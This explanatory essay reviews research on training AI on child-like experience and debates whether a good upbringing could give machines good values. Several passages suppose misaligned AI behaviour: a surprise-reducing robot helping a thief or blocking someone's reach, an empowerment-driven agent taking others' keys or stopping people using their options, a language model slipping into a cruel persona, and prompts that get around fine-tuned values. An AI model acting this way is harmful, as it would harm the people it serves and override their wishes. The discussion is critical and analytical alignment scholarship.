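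This kind of trust also differs from liking. Vanderbilt's task has only two boxes, so an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the learner picks the other box. The least useful adviser is one who is right half the time. A robot that learned this could use a tricker's advice without trusting the tricker, and it would have no reason to prefer the helper's company.

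### When reducing surprise would look like kindness

A designer could build a machine that moves to reduce surprise, although the artificial fish did not. Such a machine might sometimes help people, and when it did so would depend partly on the company it grew up in.

Suppose a robot has often watched people reach for cups, and has learned that a reach ends with the person holding the cup with probability $p$. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The robot predicts $p$, so its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the person gets the cup and $p^2$ if they do not. Now someone reaches for a cup and cannot quite get to it. If the robot pushes the cup into the person's hand, its error falls by

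$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$$

A robot raised among people who succeed 90 per cent of the time reduces its error by 0.8 when it helps. Its help would look like altruism to an observer, especially since nobody had rewarded the robot for helping.

The robot no longer resembles an altruist if it grew up among people who succeed only 30 per cent of the time. Helping would then increase its error by 0.4, so it would leave the cup where it was, and it might even move the cup out of reach of someone who was about to succeed. An altruist would be more inclined to help people who often fail.

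The robot might also wrongly push the cup at someone who had changed their mind halfway and drawn back their hand. It would help a thief reach a wallet as readily as it would help the owner. If it could look away, it might do that instead of helping, because it would then have no error about the cup to reduce. A fair test of altruism would therefore have to include people who want something unusual, people who no longer want what they reached for, and an easy way for the robot to avoid the scene.

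### When would a preference count as a value?

The artificial fish seem to meet part of the definition of a value, because they chose the familiar colour in a new tank without any reward. But a value also has to be stable, and this test can't establish that because the fish's weights were frozen. The zebrafish were still able to learn when their company changed, and they kept their preference. Their result is therefore better evidence of a stable preference, although the preference was weaker as measured by time.

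An experimenter could first let the artificial fish learn again, rewarding them for a while for approaching the other colour, then stopping the reward to see whether the old preference came back. The experimenter would also have to do this with fish raised alone, to show how much of the final behaviour came from the early company.

An experiment would also have to test what the preference is for. A fish that swims towards orange patches might follow an orange block as happily as an orange fish, and ignore its old companions if someone dyed them blue. In that case it prefers a colour, and its companions mattered only because they were orange. Lee and colleagues' agents learned shape as well as colour, so their preference may not be for colour alone.

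A harder test would put the familiar shoal behind glass, so that the fish had to swim away from it at first to get around. A fish with only a habit of swimming towards orange would press against the glass, while one that wanted to be with its companions would take the detour if it was capable of doing so. The experimenter would have to check that ability separately, by teaching the fish to get around glass for an unrelated reward. Passing the test would show only that the fish valued being near the others. Testing whether it cared what happened to them would require a situation in which it could help them by staying away.

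The trust robot's opinion of a person is an estimate that should change when the person does, so a stable opinion wouldn't show that the robot had acquired a value. A robot that kept trusting a known liar would just have a worse estimate. If growing up among honest people gave a robot any value, it would most likely be honesty, and the sticker test could be reversed to check for it. The robot would know where the sticker was and advise someone else, and it would gain something each time that person chose the wrong box.

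## Do large models learn better from a child's kind of experience?

Most of the learners described so far had small networks and small environments, such as a white chamber or an arena with two objects. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of their training, large models (the networks behind chatbots) learn to predict enormous collections of text, images or video. The data usually come in shuffled order, nobody responds to what the model does, and the model has no body.

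Large models can learn language, but they need a great deal of data. A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025). Children may need less data because their experience is better to learn from, or because they are better at learning. Researchers can begin to separate these possibilities by taking the kinds of network used in large models and training them on a child's experience.

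### Words from one child's head camera

In 2024, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*). The dataset contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances (PsyPost, 2024). The footage covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours (Neuroscience News, *AI Learns Language Like a Child*).

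The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. Suppose a ball is in view for 20 of the 50 utterances that contain the word "ball", but for only one in a hundred of the others. Training will then make the numbers for the word more like those for pictures of balls, although nobody indicates which part of the picture the word refers to.

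The network learned to match many words with the things they name, though Washington Square News (2024) reports that it struggled with knives. Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that its vocabulary and word learning fell short of a typical two-year-old's, and that it could not touch, taste or smell anything, or learn actively. The experiment showed that a fairly general network can learn some words from a child's point of view. Researchers would have to compare that point of view with other data to find out whether it is a good one to learn from.

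### The same networks on four kinds of data

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, compared models trained on four datasets, which they kept at roughly the same size. The infant data came from BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children. The other three datasets were video from cameras that adults wore, instructional videos, and photographs with captions. They trained the same two designs on each dataset. CLIP+ matches pictures with words, much as Vong's network did, and also trains on pictures alone and text alone. LLaVA learns to produce the words that go with a picture.

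The researchers suspected that the datasets differed mainly in how often the words describe what is in view. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent filming nothing in particular may be talking about lunch while the baby looks at a sock. To measure this, Lin and colleagues had an existing large model score how well each utterance fitted its picture, then scored the same utterances and pictures after pairing them at random. Write $P$ for the spread of scores among the true pairs and $Q$ for the spread among the random ones. The alignment of a dataset is

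$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

The test had about 3,700 questions on whether nouns, adjectives and whole sentences went with pictures. It used words from each network's own training data, so no network could fail because it had never met a word. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The scores are averages over three networks of each kind:

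| Training data | Alignment | CLIP+, per cent correct | LLaVA, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.01 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.02 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

For these networks, then, a child's kind of experience was a much worse teacher than a similar amount of captioned photographs.

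To check whether alignment was responsible, the researchers gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+ scored 66.5 with every caption right, 65.9 with a quarter of them shuffled, 64.6 with half, 61.2 with three quarters and 48.8 with all of them. Alignment matters, but the network learned surprisingly well even when most of the captions were wrong. The wrong captions probably cancelled each other out, as the wrong examples did for Nagai and colleagues' gaze-following robot.

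So more than three-quarters of the utterances in the infant footage must be mismatched with what's on screen, or the footage must lack something besides alignment. A rough calculation suggests that the mismatch is that high. Suppose every utterance either fits its picture as well as a caption would or has nothing to do with it. When few utterances fit, the alignment score is about half the share that do. The infant footage scored 0.012 with one scoring model and 0.059 with a newer one, so between about 2% and 12% of utterances would fit what the child was looking at. But the utterances were also only half as long as the captions, at about five words each, and a camera on a moving head often takes poor pictures. Lin and colleagues' shuffled captions don't test the effect of either difference.

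Lin and colleagues call it a paradox that infants succeed with input like this when networks fail. The small amount of footage may explain part of the paradox. At 12 waking hours a day, 863 hours is about 72 days of one child's life, and these hours came from 31 children with different homes, toys and parents. Pooling the footage might also help explain why Vong's network did better with much less of it, since the same objects, such as a ball, keep reappearing in a single home. But the tests also differed, because Vong and colleagues looked at how words map onto things, while the newer test also covers grammar and rare words.

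An infant also gets information that a still frame with a line of transcript leaves out. Speech often concerns something that has just happened or is about to, so a learner has to connect words with things over longer periods. The infant can also follow a parent's gaze or pointing, and can act on objects and see what happens. Lin and colleagues suggest building networks that can use such cues. They have turned their test into a public challenge in which competitors may train only on BabyView. Because the data will stay the same, any improvement that closes much of the gap will have come from the learner.

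### A thousand days of speech, in order

Princeton's First 1,000 Days project recorded far more of each child's life, with cameras and microphones running 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes. In *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues used the recordings from eight of the homes to train a separate model for each child, each on 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio.

Each model started with random weights and learned only from sound. One part learned its own set of 512 labels and assigned one to every 20 milliseconds of speech. A second part learned to predict the next label from those before it. The model received each day's speech in the order the family had spoken it, starting with two hours a day and rising to eight by the age of 14 months. The researchers slowed the second part's learning at first because predicting labels is pointless while the labels are still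 changing.

The sound was cleaner than in a real home because the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud, in a mixture of eight women's voices, one of them matched to the mother's. This removed noise and overlapping speech, but also the natural intonation, which is a large part of how adults change their speech for babies.

The models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds the researchers counted in English. Their vocabularies also grew at nearly the children's pace. The parents filled in a standard vocabulary checklist every month, and the researchers used 649 of its words. Each model reached successive fractions of those words within an average of 22 days of when its child did.

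That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers set several of each model's controls from the vocabulary record of the child it was supposed to match. The number of training steps by a given age was

$$\text{steps} = H \times X \times U$$

where $H$ is the hours of speech so far, $X$ is how many times over the model practised each day's amount, and $U$ is the number of weight updates per hour. For each child, the researchers chose $U$ so that the model reached about 100,000 steps, roughly what the labelling part needed to settle, at the age when the child understood 50 words. They timed the increase in the second part's learning rate to the age when the child knew half the list, and they picked the value of $X$ that gave the best match. A model whose word learning speeds up when its child's did will naturally reach the halfway point at a similar age. A stronger test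 would fix these settings using seven of the children and then predict the eighth child's progress from the recordings alone.

The children and the models were also learning somewhat different things. Parents reported which words their child understood, while a model got credit for a word once it had confidently predicted nearly all of the word's sounds at least 15 times. A model might complete "throw the ba–" correctly every time without having learned what a ball is, since it had never seen one. These models are good evidence that household speech contains enough regularity for a general learner to find words in it, but they don't show whether it could learn what the words mean.

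### Dense recordings, or just more of them?

Raviv and colleagues also trained the model of one child, whom they call Coral, on only part of each day's recorded speech. With 10 per cent of the speech, the model had learned none of the listed words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it had learned 80, and with 70 per cent it had learned about nine tenths as many as with all of it. The researchers conclude that a model needs very dense recordings.

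A simpler explanation is that the thinned-out model may have been much like a younger one, because it received less speech in total. If the daily hours rise steadily from two to eight, the full recordings supply about 4,200 hours of speech by 24 months, and 30 per cent of that is about 1,260 hours. The full recordings pass 1,260 hours shortly before Coral's first birthday, when she understood 97 words. To test whether density itself matters, one could give a model 30 per cent of each day's speech for over three times as long.

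Even with the full recordings, the model needed about 25 to 30 passes to learn words well, and it learned them poorly with five or fewer. The researchers repeated the speech by replaying recordings from earlier days at the end of each day, favouring recent ones, and compared this with the way the brain seems to replay experience during sleep. Coral heard around ten million words a year, but her model processed several hundred million in two years, counting repeats. A child may learn more from each hearing, or may also replay a great deal of speech at night.

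The replay also weakens the chronological order of the training. On a given day, one pass in 25 was over new speech and the rest were over earlier speech. The main comparisons varied the amount of speech and replay, so they can't show whether chronological order helped. The obvious control would be an identical model trained on the same speech in shuffled order, with the same number of passes.

### Grammar from a child's amount of text

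Text is easier to study, because it is easy to obtain and a network can learn from it without images. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train language models on quantities of text closer to what a child meets. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) reports that by the first round in 2023, the best small models had come close to human grammar with about as many words as a child of 12 to 14 has heard. Large models therefore don't need most of their trillions of training words to learn grammar. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks BabyLM showed that models can learn grammar from limited data, but that current designs get stuck on common sense and on physical and social reasoning, according to Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*.

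A fourteen-year-old has still heard far more words than a toddler. Models might learn faster from speech addressed to children, since adults simplify it and repeat themselves. But the main public collection of such speech is small. Its North American English part has about five million words, at most what one child hears in a year, and little of that is speech to babies under one.

Lin and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence. Before combining words with pictures, they trained language networks on the text of each dataset alone and tested them on grammar and word meaning, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A BERT network, which learns by filling in missing words, scored lowest when trained on the speech around infants, at 72.4 per cent compared with 75.2 to 77.9 per cent for the other three sources. A GPT-2 network, which learns by predicting the next word, scored highest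 on grammar when trained on that speech, at 61.7 per cent compared with 56.5 to 58.4 per cent for the others.

Which text teaches better therefore depends on the learner, as it did when Pandey and colleagues compared images from a chick's chamber with everyday video. The speech recorded around infants was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers matched the datasets roughly by number of utterances and its utterances were short. Per word, it may have been quite good. But much of it was spoken near a child rather than to one, and the networks only read it. Nobody answered them or rephrased a sentence they had misunderstood, and such responses are a large part of what makes speech to children special.

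### Why shuffled data are hard to give up

Nobody yet raises a large model day by day, partly because experience accumulates slowly. The eight families in Raviv and colleagues' study recorded from February 2022 to May 2025. Training a model on 30 months of one child's speech then took 42 hours on a single chip, so computing power was not the bottleneck.

A recording also can't adapt to the learner. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* points out that what people say to a child depends on what the child already understands. A model that learns more slowly than the recorded child soon gets speech meant for someone more advanced. A program that could generate speech for any age or level of skill would avoid this. But a generator trained on a few million words may add little to what those words already contain.

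Ordered data also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when new training changes the same weights. Suppose a network identifies dogs by two clues, whether an animal has four legs and whether it barks. Their weights, $a$ and $b$, start at zero. Training first uses only dogs, for which the output $a + b$ should be 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. It then uses only cats, for which the output should be 0. A cat has four legs but doesn't bark, so its output is just $a$, which falls to 0 while $b$ stays at 0.5. The output for a dog has now dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the second stage of training included no dogs.

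If the dogs and cats arrive mixed together, only $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ fit both, and the network gets every animal right. Shuffling therefore affects what the network learns. Each small batch of data resembles the whole collection, so the network never goes long without practice on any topic.

Lin and colleagues' networks had a problem like the one with the dogs and cats. LLaVA first learned to see from pictures alone and then trained on captions. When all the captions were wrong, its final score on tests of vision was 18.5. CLIP+, which kept practising on plain pictures throughout, scored 55.5. The two designs differ in other ways, but Lin and colleagues partly credit the continued practice for the higher score. Raviv and colleagues' nightly replay probably protected old learning in the same way. Both remedies take extra computation, and the more old material a learner mixes in, the less its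 training follows the original order.

When the order of training data does affect what a model learns, long pretraining may erase the effect. The toy network kept relying on the outlines of cats only because this shortcut never failed on later pictures. A large model trains on such varied material that an early shortcut will probably fail somewhere and get corrected. Results on early blur in image networks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a model trained on most of the public internet.

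### Models that stop learning when people start using them

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that the main problem is instead that a model learns "essentially *nothing*" after its release. If the world changes, human experts have to collect new data and train it again. They also decide what data each phase of training uses and when to move to the next. A child does all of this without help, switching between watching, trying things out and listening to instructions.

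The paper divides learning into two modes. System A learns from observation, as a network does when it predicts the next frame of a video. It scales well, but it can't select the data it needs next and has difficulty telling causes from coincidences. System B learns from action. It can discover things it hasn't been shown, but it often needs a huge number of attempts even for simple tasks, and someone has to specify a reward. Dupoux and colleagues propose a third component, System M, to direct the other two. It would select the data and switch between observation and action, jobs that engineers do today.

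On this view, a fixed syllabus from simple to complex would not be enough, because engineers would still be choosing the lessons. The robot dog on its play mat came closer to choosing its own, because it moved on when its progress slowed. Dupoux and colleagues do mention staging, but they say the body provides it, through a baby's poor eyesight and muscles that work together in groups. Their paper is a proposal, and its hardest step may be producing System M. They want to do this through a process modelled on evolution, with one round of optimisation running inside another, which could take a great deal of computation.

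Some recent systems do keep something from their experience. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models write notes while they work, then review and correct them between sessions, which Anthropic calls dreaming. A model playing the video game *Pokémon Red* had noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. Each time it left the building, it therefore acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then let the model compare its notes with the exact log of the session. It found and corrected the mistake, then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

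This is a single error in one game, but the comparison is fair because the model and the rest of its notes were the same. Qubit also reports that a newer model, Fable 5, won four badges in the game while the older Sonnet 3.7 won one. Fable 5 took less than a twentieth as many notes, and Anthropic says it wrote down only what it would not see again in the game. That comparison is weaker evidence about notes because the newer model is better at many things.

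Dreaming in this sense resembles the Princeton replay, since both go back over a record of the day. But the replay changed the model's weights, while the notes are text that the model reads later. Notes work well for facts, such as where a building stands, but would be less useful for learning to catch a ball, which people can't learn from a written description either.

### How far a model gets without a childhood

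Models trained without anything like a child's experience already do well at several things that might seem to require it. Lin and colleagues gave their test to four existing models trained on web-scale data, which scored between 78.8 and 93.4 per cent. Other networks, trained on infant footage, had scored close to chance on the same questions. One of the four web-trained models, a full-sized LLaVA, scored 93.4 per cent, while a model of the same general design trained on infant footage scored 50.5. These results show that a model can learn to connect words with pictures without a body or a caregiver. They don't show that web data are better hour for hour, because the amounts of training data differed enormously.

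Adding sight to a language network also did surprisingly little to improve its language. Lin and colleagues tested networks before and after they trained with pictures. CLIP+ stayed within about two per cent of its earlier score, and LLaVA lost 10 to 14 per cent with the captioned photographs, even when the captions were right. The networks gained essentially nothing even on questions about visible properties of objects, where sight ought to help. These results don't support the idea that a model's language must improve once it can see the things that words describe, though better ways of combining sight and language may exist.

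Models can pass through something like developmental stages without anyone arranging them. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues studied how the brain represents language at different ages, and found slower, word-level representations in certain regions only in older people. Large language models followed a similar path during training, and ended up with representations that the researchers could identify only in adult brains. Such an order can arise because some things are easier to learn than others or have to be learned first, so it is not evidence that a teacher should impose the order.

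Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes two models that Kfir Dolev, Yoav Levine and their collaborators trained together from scratch, without any real-world data. One wrote short computer programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first model received feedback on how much its programs helped the second to learn, and got better at producing ones that suited the second's current ability. The second model became better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, and it also learned faster when later trained on real data.

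The exercises contained no objects, people or physical events, so a learner can acquire some general skill at prediction from structure alone. But the training was staged in one respect, because the exercises depended on the pupil's progress. This feedback resembles the robot dog's reward for learning progress. Training a second pupil on the same exercises in shuffled order would show whether their timing mattered. The models were small, and the researchers stress that the method can't teach a model any facts about the world.

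### What a child's experience might still add

The strongest argument for raising models like children has been that children need so little data. In the experiments so far, training on a child's data has not made networks similarly efficient. Lin and colleagues' networks learned less from infant footage than from a similar amount of captioned photographs, and Raviv and colleagues' models needed many passes over each day's speech. The efficiency seems to come largely from the child's own abilities to know where to look, remember what happened a minute ago and ask questions. A network with some of those abilities might learn very well from infant footage. With present designs, it is more efficient to have people write captions for photographs.

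Robustness is a more promising reason to train large models on a child's kind of experience. Models trained on tidy web data do worse with the views that a moving person or robot gets. Lin and colleagues cite a set of questions about video from wearable cameras, of which models answered between 24 and 52 per cent correctly. But networks trained only on footage from wearable cameras scored close to chance on the researchers' own test. A model seems more likely to benefit from messy footage after it has learned what words mean from clearer examples. That would be a kind of staging, although a child doesn't get a head start from captioned examples.

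First-hand experience is hardest to replace when learning physical skills. Dupoux and colleagues point out that babies see people walking all day, yet they roll, crawl and wobble before they can walk themselves. But observation can make practice easier. Many robots now use a vision network that somebody else trained on images, so they don't have to learn to see while they learn to move. In other work, a network first learned to predict recorded movements of a simulated humanoid. This made it easier to learn from reward later, and the resulting skill carried over to difficult ground in the real world.

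These robots get what observation can teach from large models and learn the rest by acting. Whether the observation should come from a child's point of view is an open question. One could test this by training the vision of one robot on captioned photographs and that of an identical robot on infants' head-camera video, then giving both the same hours of practice with the same objects. Infant footage often shows hands reaching for things at close range, which few captioned photographs do, so it might finally have an advantage in a test of grasping.

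## Would a good upbringing give a machine good values?

Several researchers have suggested raising machines to be good as well as capable, as parents hope to raise their children. These proposals concern values such as kindness, in machines that might become as capable as people, whereas the artificial fish acquired at most a preference for a colour.

### The argument for upbringing

The argument can be set out in four steps:

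1. People get many of their values from the way others raise them.
2. A machine as capable as a person will also learn most of what it knows from experience.
3. Its builders can control that experience more completely than any parent can.
4. Therefore, its builders can give it good values by raising it well.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher who studies how children learn, supports the first step in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2024). She compares giving AI the right goals to a problem people have always had. Each generation consists of new minds that will live in a different world from their parents'. Parents can't write rules for a world they have never seen, so they need to pass on goals that still work there, and caregiving is one way to do that.

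Gopnik calls caregiving a metaphor and says that nobody is close to raising AI systems as if they were human. She observes in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence* that more intelligent animals tend to cooperate more and have longer childhoods with more carers. But those animals evolved in groups whose young needed care. A machine could become intelligent without that history, so the pattern doesn't show that it would become cooperative.

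Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, describe virtual worlds, loosely modelled on preschools, for teaching and evaluating early versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), Goertzel had already recommended raising young AI systems in virtual worlds because developers would not have to deal with physical sensors and motors. *Raising AI* (2014) says that a baby's upbringing largely determines how much of its potential intelligence it realises, and applies the same idea to machines.

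That argument is about ability. A machine that learned to share blocks in a preschool might have learned to value fairness, or it might have learned only that teachers reward sharing. A proponent of the fourth step also has to explain how the machine would come to care about what it has learned.

### Raising agents in simulated societies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, tries to supply that explanation in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He proposes raising agents in simulated societies, which he calls simboxes. These would range from a simple text adventure game run by a language model to elaborate fantasy worlds in which agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete to survive.

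A newborn agent needs a motive before it knows anything about others. Cannell would start it with empowerment, which is roughly the ability to influence what happens next. A standard way to measure this is

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the situation that follows, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The agent's empowerment is the highest value it can reach by varying how often it takes each action. If every action has one certain result, $E$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can enter two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment. A key to six more rooms raises this to 3 bits, so the agent has a reason to pick up the key although nobody rewards it for collecting keys. It would have the same reason to take the key from someone else, and Cannell calls the motive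 obviously dangerous.

To get what it wants, the agent has to predict the others around it, and it therefore learns what they want. Cannell thinks this part comes free in any rich enough social environment. But a swindler also understands what people want. The agent's own utility, the score it uses to compare plans, has to start depending on how well others do by their own standards. Schematically,

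$$U = (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{self}} + \lambda \sum_j w_j\,\hat{U}_j$$

where $\hat{U}_j$ is the agent's estimate of how well agent $j$ is doing, and $w_j$ is how much agent $j$ counts. During development, $\lambda$ rises from 0 towards 1, and a selfish infant becomes an altruistic adult.

It is hard to find $\hat{U}_j$ inside the network because the agent learns it gradually, and it could end up anywhere among billions of connections. Cannell believes evolution solved this with "correlation-guided proxy matching", in which a crude inborn detector responds at about the same moments as the right learned circuit, and the brain uses the match to find that circuit and connect to it.

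The human brainstem may have a crude detector for faces. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* mentions evidence that part of it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces contain. A circuit that has learned to recognise faces properly would often be active at the same time, so an inborn reaction to the blobs could become a reaction to faces. As a shortcut for machines, Cannell suggests that engineers could raise one agent, inspect it to find its circuit for other agents' goals, and build a copy of that circuit into the next agent as the detector.

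In Cannell's plan, upbringing gives the agent others to learn about, while its designers supply the first motive, the connection to other agents' interests, and the change from selfishness to altruism. He therefore rejects the simple argument that a good upbringing is enough to give a machine good values. He describes his plan as a design sketch that needs testing at scale.

Byrnes also questions Cannell's plan to have the adult agent increase other agents' empowerment, as a stand-in for whatever they care about. People gather money and opportunities partly to use them for friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that only wanted people to have options might try to stop them from using those options up, or even from wanting to. Cannell replies that designers could have the AI maximise people's empowerment in 2048, for example, so that it would not care how they used it in 2049. They could also give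 it a separate model of people's short-term wishes. Byrnes agrees that a stable goal with a fixed date would avoid this objection.

The plan also raises a moral problem, because it places many minds in harsh worlds to see how they behave. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking their pain where possible, and storing agents instead of deleting them, which he estimates would cost about $100 a year per agent.

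### A lever without its machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against raising machines to be kind in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). He took the name from a science fiction show that someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. Their captain removes the control lever from its bridge and fits it to his own ship, which can then pass through solid objects too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled.

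Yudkowsky thinks that a kind word or a scolding works through machinery already in the child's brain. Parents notice what they do because they do it only some of the time, but they overlook the machinery because it is always there and every child they know has it.

Yudkowsky also draws on evolution. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything an animal with a permanent thick coat needs, plus a way to sense cold and make it trigger the coat's growth. In the same way, he argues, a machine that becomes kind only if it has kind parents would need a more complicated design than one that is kind regardless, so anyone who can't build the simpler machine can't build the more complicated one either.

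The built-in response also doesn't have to copy the environment. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop a language with full grammar. Returning kindness for kindness makes sense in a species that evolved in groups, where cooperation could benefit individuals over repeated encounters. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would not have that response, so it would still only want to make paperclips after being raised by loving parents.

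The coat comparison works well for simple responses, but less well when the environment supplies most of the detail. A program that can learn any language from text may be much shorter than one that contains all of French. Designers might likewise build a machine that could learn what kindness involves, even if they couldn't define kindness themselves. They would still have to make the machine act on what it had learned, because a kind upbringing would not make it do so.

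### A rock and a chess program in a loving home

Byrnes has made the same objection with simpler examples, in an online exchange with someone who argued that nurture matters more than nature for AI. He first gave the example of a rock raised by a loving family, which just sits there. When the other person replied that he meant an AI, not a rock, Byrnes proposed a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years. This program is an AI and lives in the same home as a child would, but it learns to judge chess positions and learns nothing about kindness.

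The chess example shows that a program's environment does not automatically become its training data. The program's design determines which events change its weights, and in which direction. If nothing a parent says affects the program's rewards or predictions, the program won't learn from what the parent says.

Even the environment depends partly on the learner. Byrnes points out that most children play together because they want to, while some prefer to be alone. An AI with no wish to play would not have a normal childhood, even in a house full of children. That wish would most likely have to come from its designers.

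In the hardest case Byrnes raises for the argument, engineers copy the brain of a person who is incapable of guilt and enjoys hurting people, give the copy a human body, and have a loving family raise it. Byrnes expects it to grow into the same kind of adult. He bases this on twin and adoption studies, which he reads as showing that parents have little effect on personality within the usual range of homes. The studies can't show what an upbringing far outside that range would do, and Byrnes excludes severe abuse and neglect from his claim. But people who propose a good upbringing for machines usually mean a home within that range.

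### What a language model takes from its data

After Yudkowsky made his argument, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment it grew up in. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that somebody had designed the AI to depend on that environment.

Large language models depend on their environment more than the chess program does, which would play the same chess in a different family. Training a language model on different text would change which languages it writes, which facts it gets right and how politely it answers. Byrnes's opponent pointed out that the best way to predict what such a model will write about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to study the model's weights. Much of what people write also expresses values, so a model that predicts the text well has to represent those values in some form.

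Byrnes agrees that a machine which imitates people could end up behaving like them, but he doesn't regard this as a childhood. Suppose a model learns to predict video of a family, and also receives a signal when its own battery is low. It will learn when people say they are hungry, but it will ignore its own signal because the battery level doesn't help it predict the next frame. A model could similarly learn when people are kind without acquiring any reason of its own to be kind.

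The model may not need such a reason if it always acts as it predicts a kind person would. But its training text also includes cruel people, and a change of context could lead it to predict, and act like, one of them instead.

The disagreement is partly about what "nature" and "nurture" mean. Byrnes's opponent counted both the data and the training procedure as nurture, and things like transistors and transformers as nature. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would call the training procedure part of the design. The opponent also conceded that programmers have to shape how the learner interacts with its surroundings, though he thought a light touch would do. Even he did not expect good values to arrive in time without work, because he thought AI might become powerful before it became wise, kill people, and regret it later.

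Byrnes and Cannell are even closer in their views. Both want to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AI, and Cannell found it reasonable that a full description of what people find rewarding might take thousands of lines. They disagree about how much of that description matters. Byrnes guesses that the social instincts include about 30 separate reactions and that Cannell expects about five. For example, Byrnes thinks people have an inborn drive for status, while Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because other people's opinions of them affect what they can do.

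If Cannell is right, designers need to build in fewer motives, and upbringing can shape more of a machine's values. An experimenter could test this by giving simulated agents curiosity and empowerment but no social motives, raising them in groups, and seeing whether they begin to seek status. If they did, this would show that a few general motives can be enough to produce status-seeking, though people might still have an inborn drive for it as well. The result would not explain kindness, since an agent can seek status for selfish reasons.

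Progress in language models has not changed Byrnes's mind. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that brain-like AI would keep learning and have an explicit reward function, and that no one yet knows how to design this function safely.

### Raising a language model on chosen text

The early environment of a language model is the text it learns to predict. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting that text. Developers currently train a model further after pretraining so that it is helpful and refuses harmful requests. Aydin and colleagues compare this step to "putting lipstick on a pig" because they think it leaves the model's values superficial, so a clever prompt can get around them.

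Their alternative, model raising, has five elements:

| Element | What changes in the training text | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First-person perspective | One "I" perceives everything, and for instance announces that it is reading *Moby Dick* before the novel starts | The model has one character to fall back on |
| Lived experience | Facts come with a setting, such as a grandfather explaining forestry | The model learns values along with facts |
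| Social interaction | The "I" takes part in conversations as a student, friend or relative | The model learns social norms as a participant |
| Scaffolded order | Simple definitions of honesty come first and hard dilemmas last | Values develop along with knowledge |
| Early commitment | The text reflects chosen values from the very beginning | Bad characters have less chance to take hold |

Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so an existing model would do it. This teacher model would hold its values only superficially, as ordinary models do, but malicious users would have no access to it. A student model would then learn only from the teacher's text. Aydin and colleagues hope that the student would know as much as the teacher and hold its values more firmly.

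They acknowledge that someone would have to choose the values in advance, and that companies might find the finished model harder to adapt to different products. They also say the method may not be enough on its own. They report no experiment and present the elements as ideas for others to develop.

Model raising partly answers the objection about the chess program, because everything in the text affects what the model learns. But it is less clear that the model would learn as a participant, because it would be predicting a finished script in which nobody responds to what it does. In one sample conversation, a grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees. A model trained on the whole conversation would learn to write the grandfather's lines as well as the child's. Trainers could have it learn only from the lines of the "I", but it would then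 miss much of what the grandfather teaches.

The grandfather's lesson also gives a selfish reason for being kind. A model that absorbed it might treat kindness as a strategy, not a value in the sense used here, and drop it when unkindness brought more benefit. To teach kindness as a value, the text would have to show the "I" being kind when it gained nothing, and preferably when nobody found out.

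The *Moby Dick* example has a more practical problem. Suppose a novel has 200,000 words and the model trains on it in passages of 2,000 words. An opening sentence about reading the book appears in only one passage out of a hundred, and the other 99 are unchanged. The teacher would have to put a reminder in every passage. A 20-word reminder would add only 1 per cent to the text, but the model might learn to ignore such a predictable sentence.

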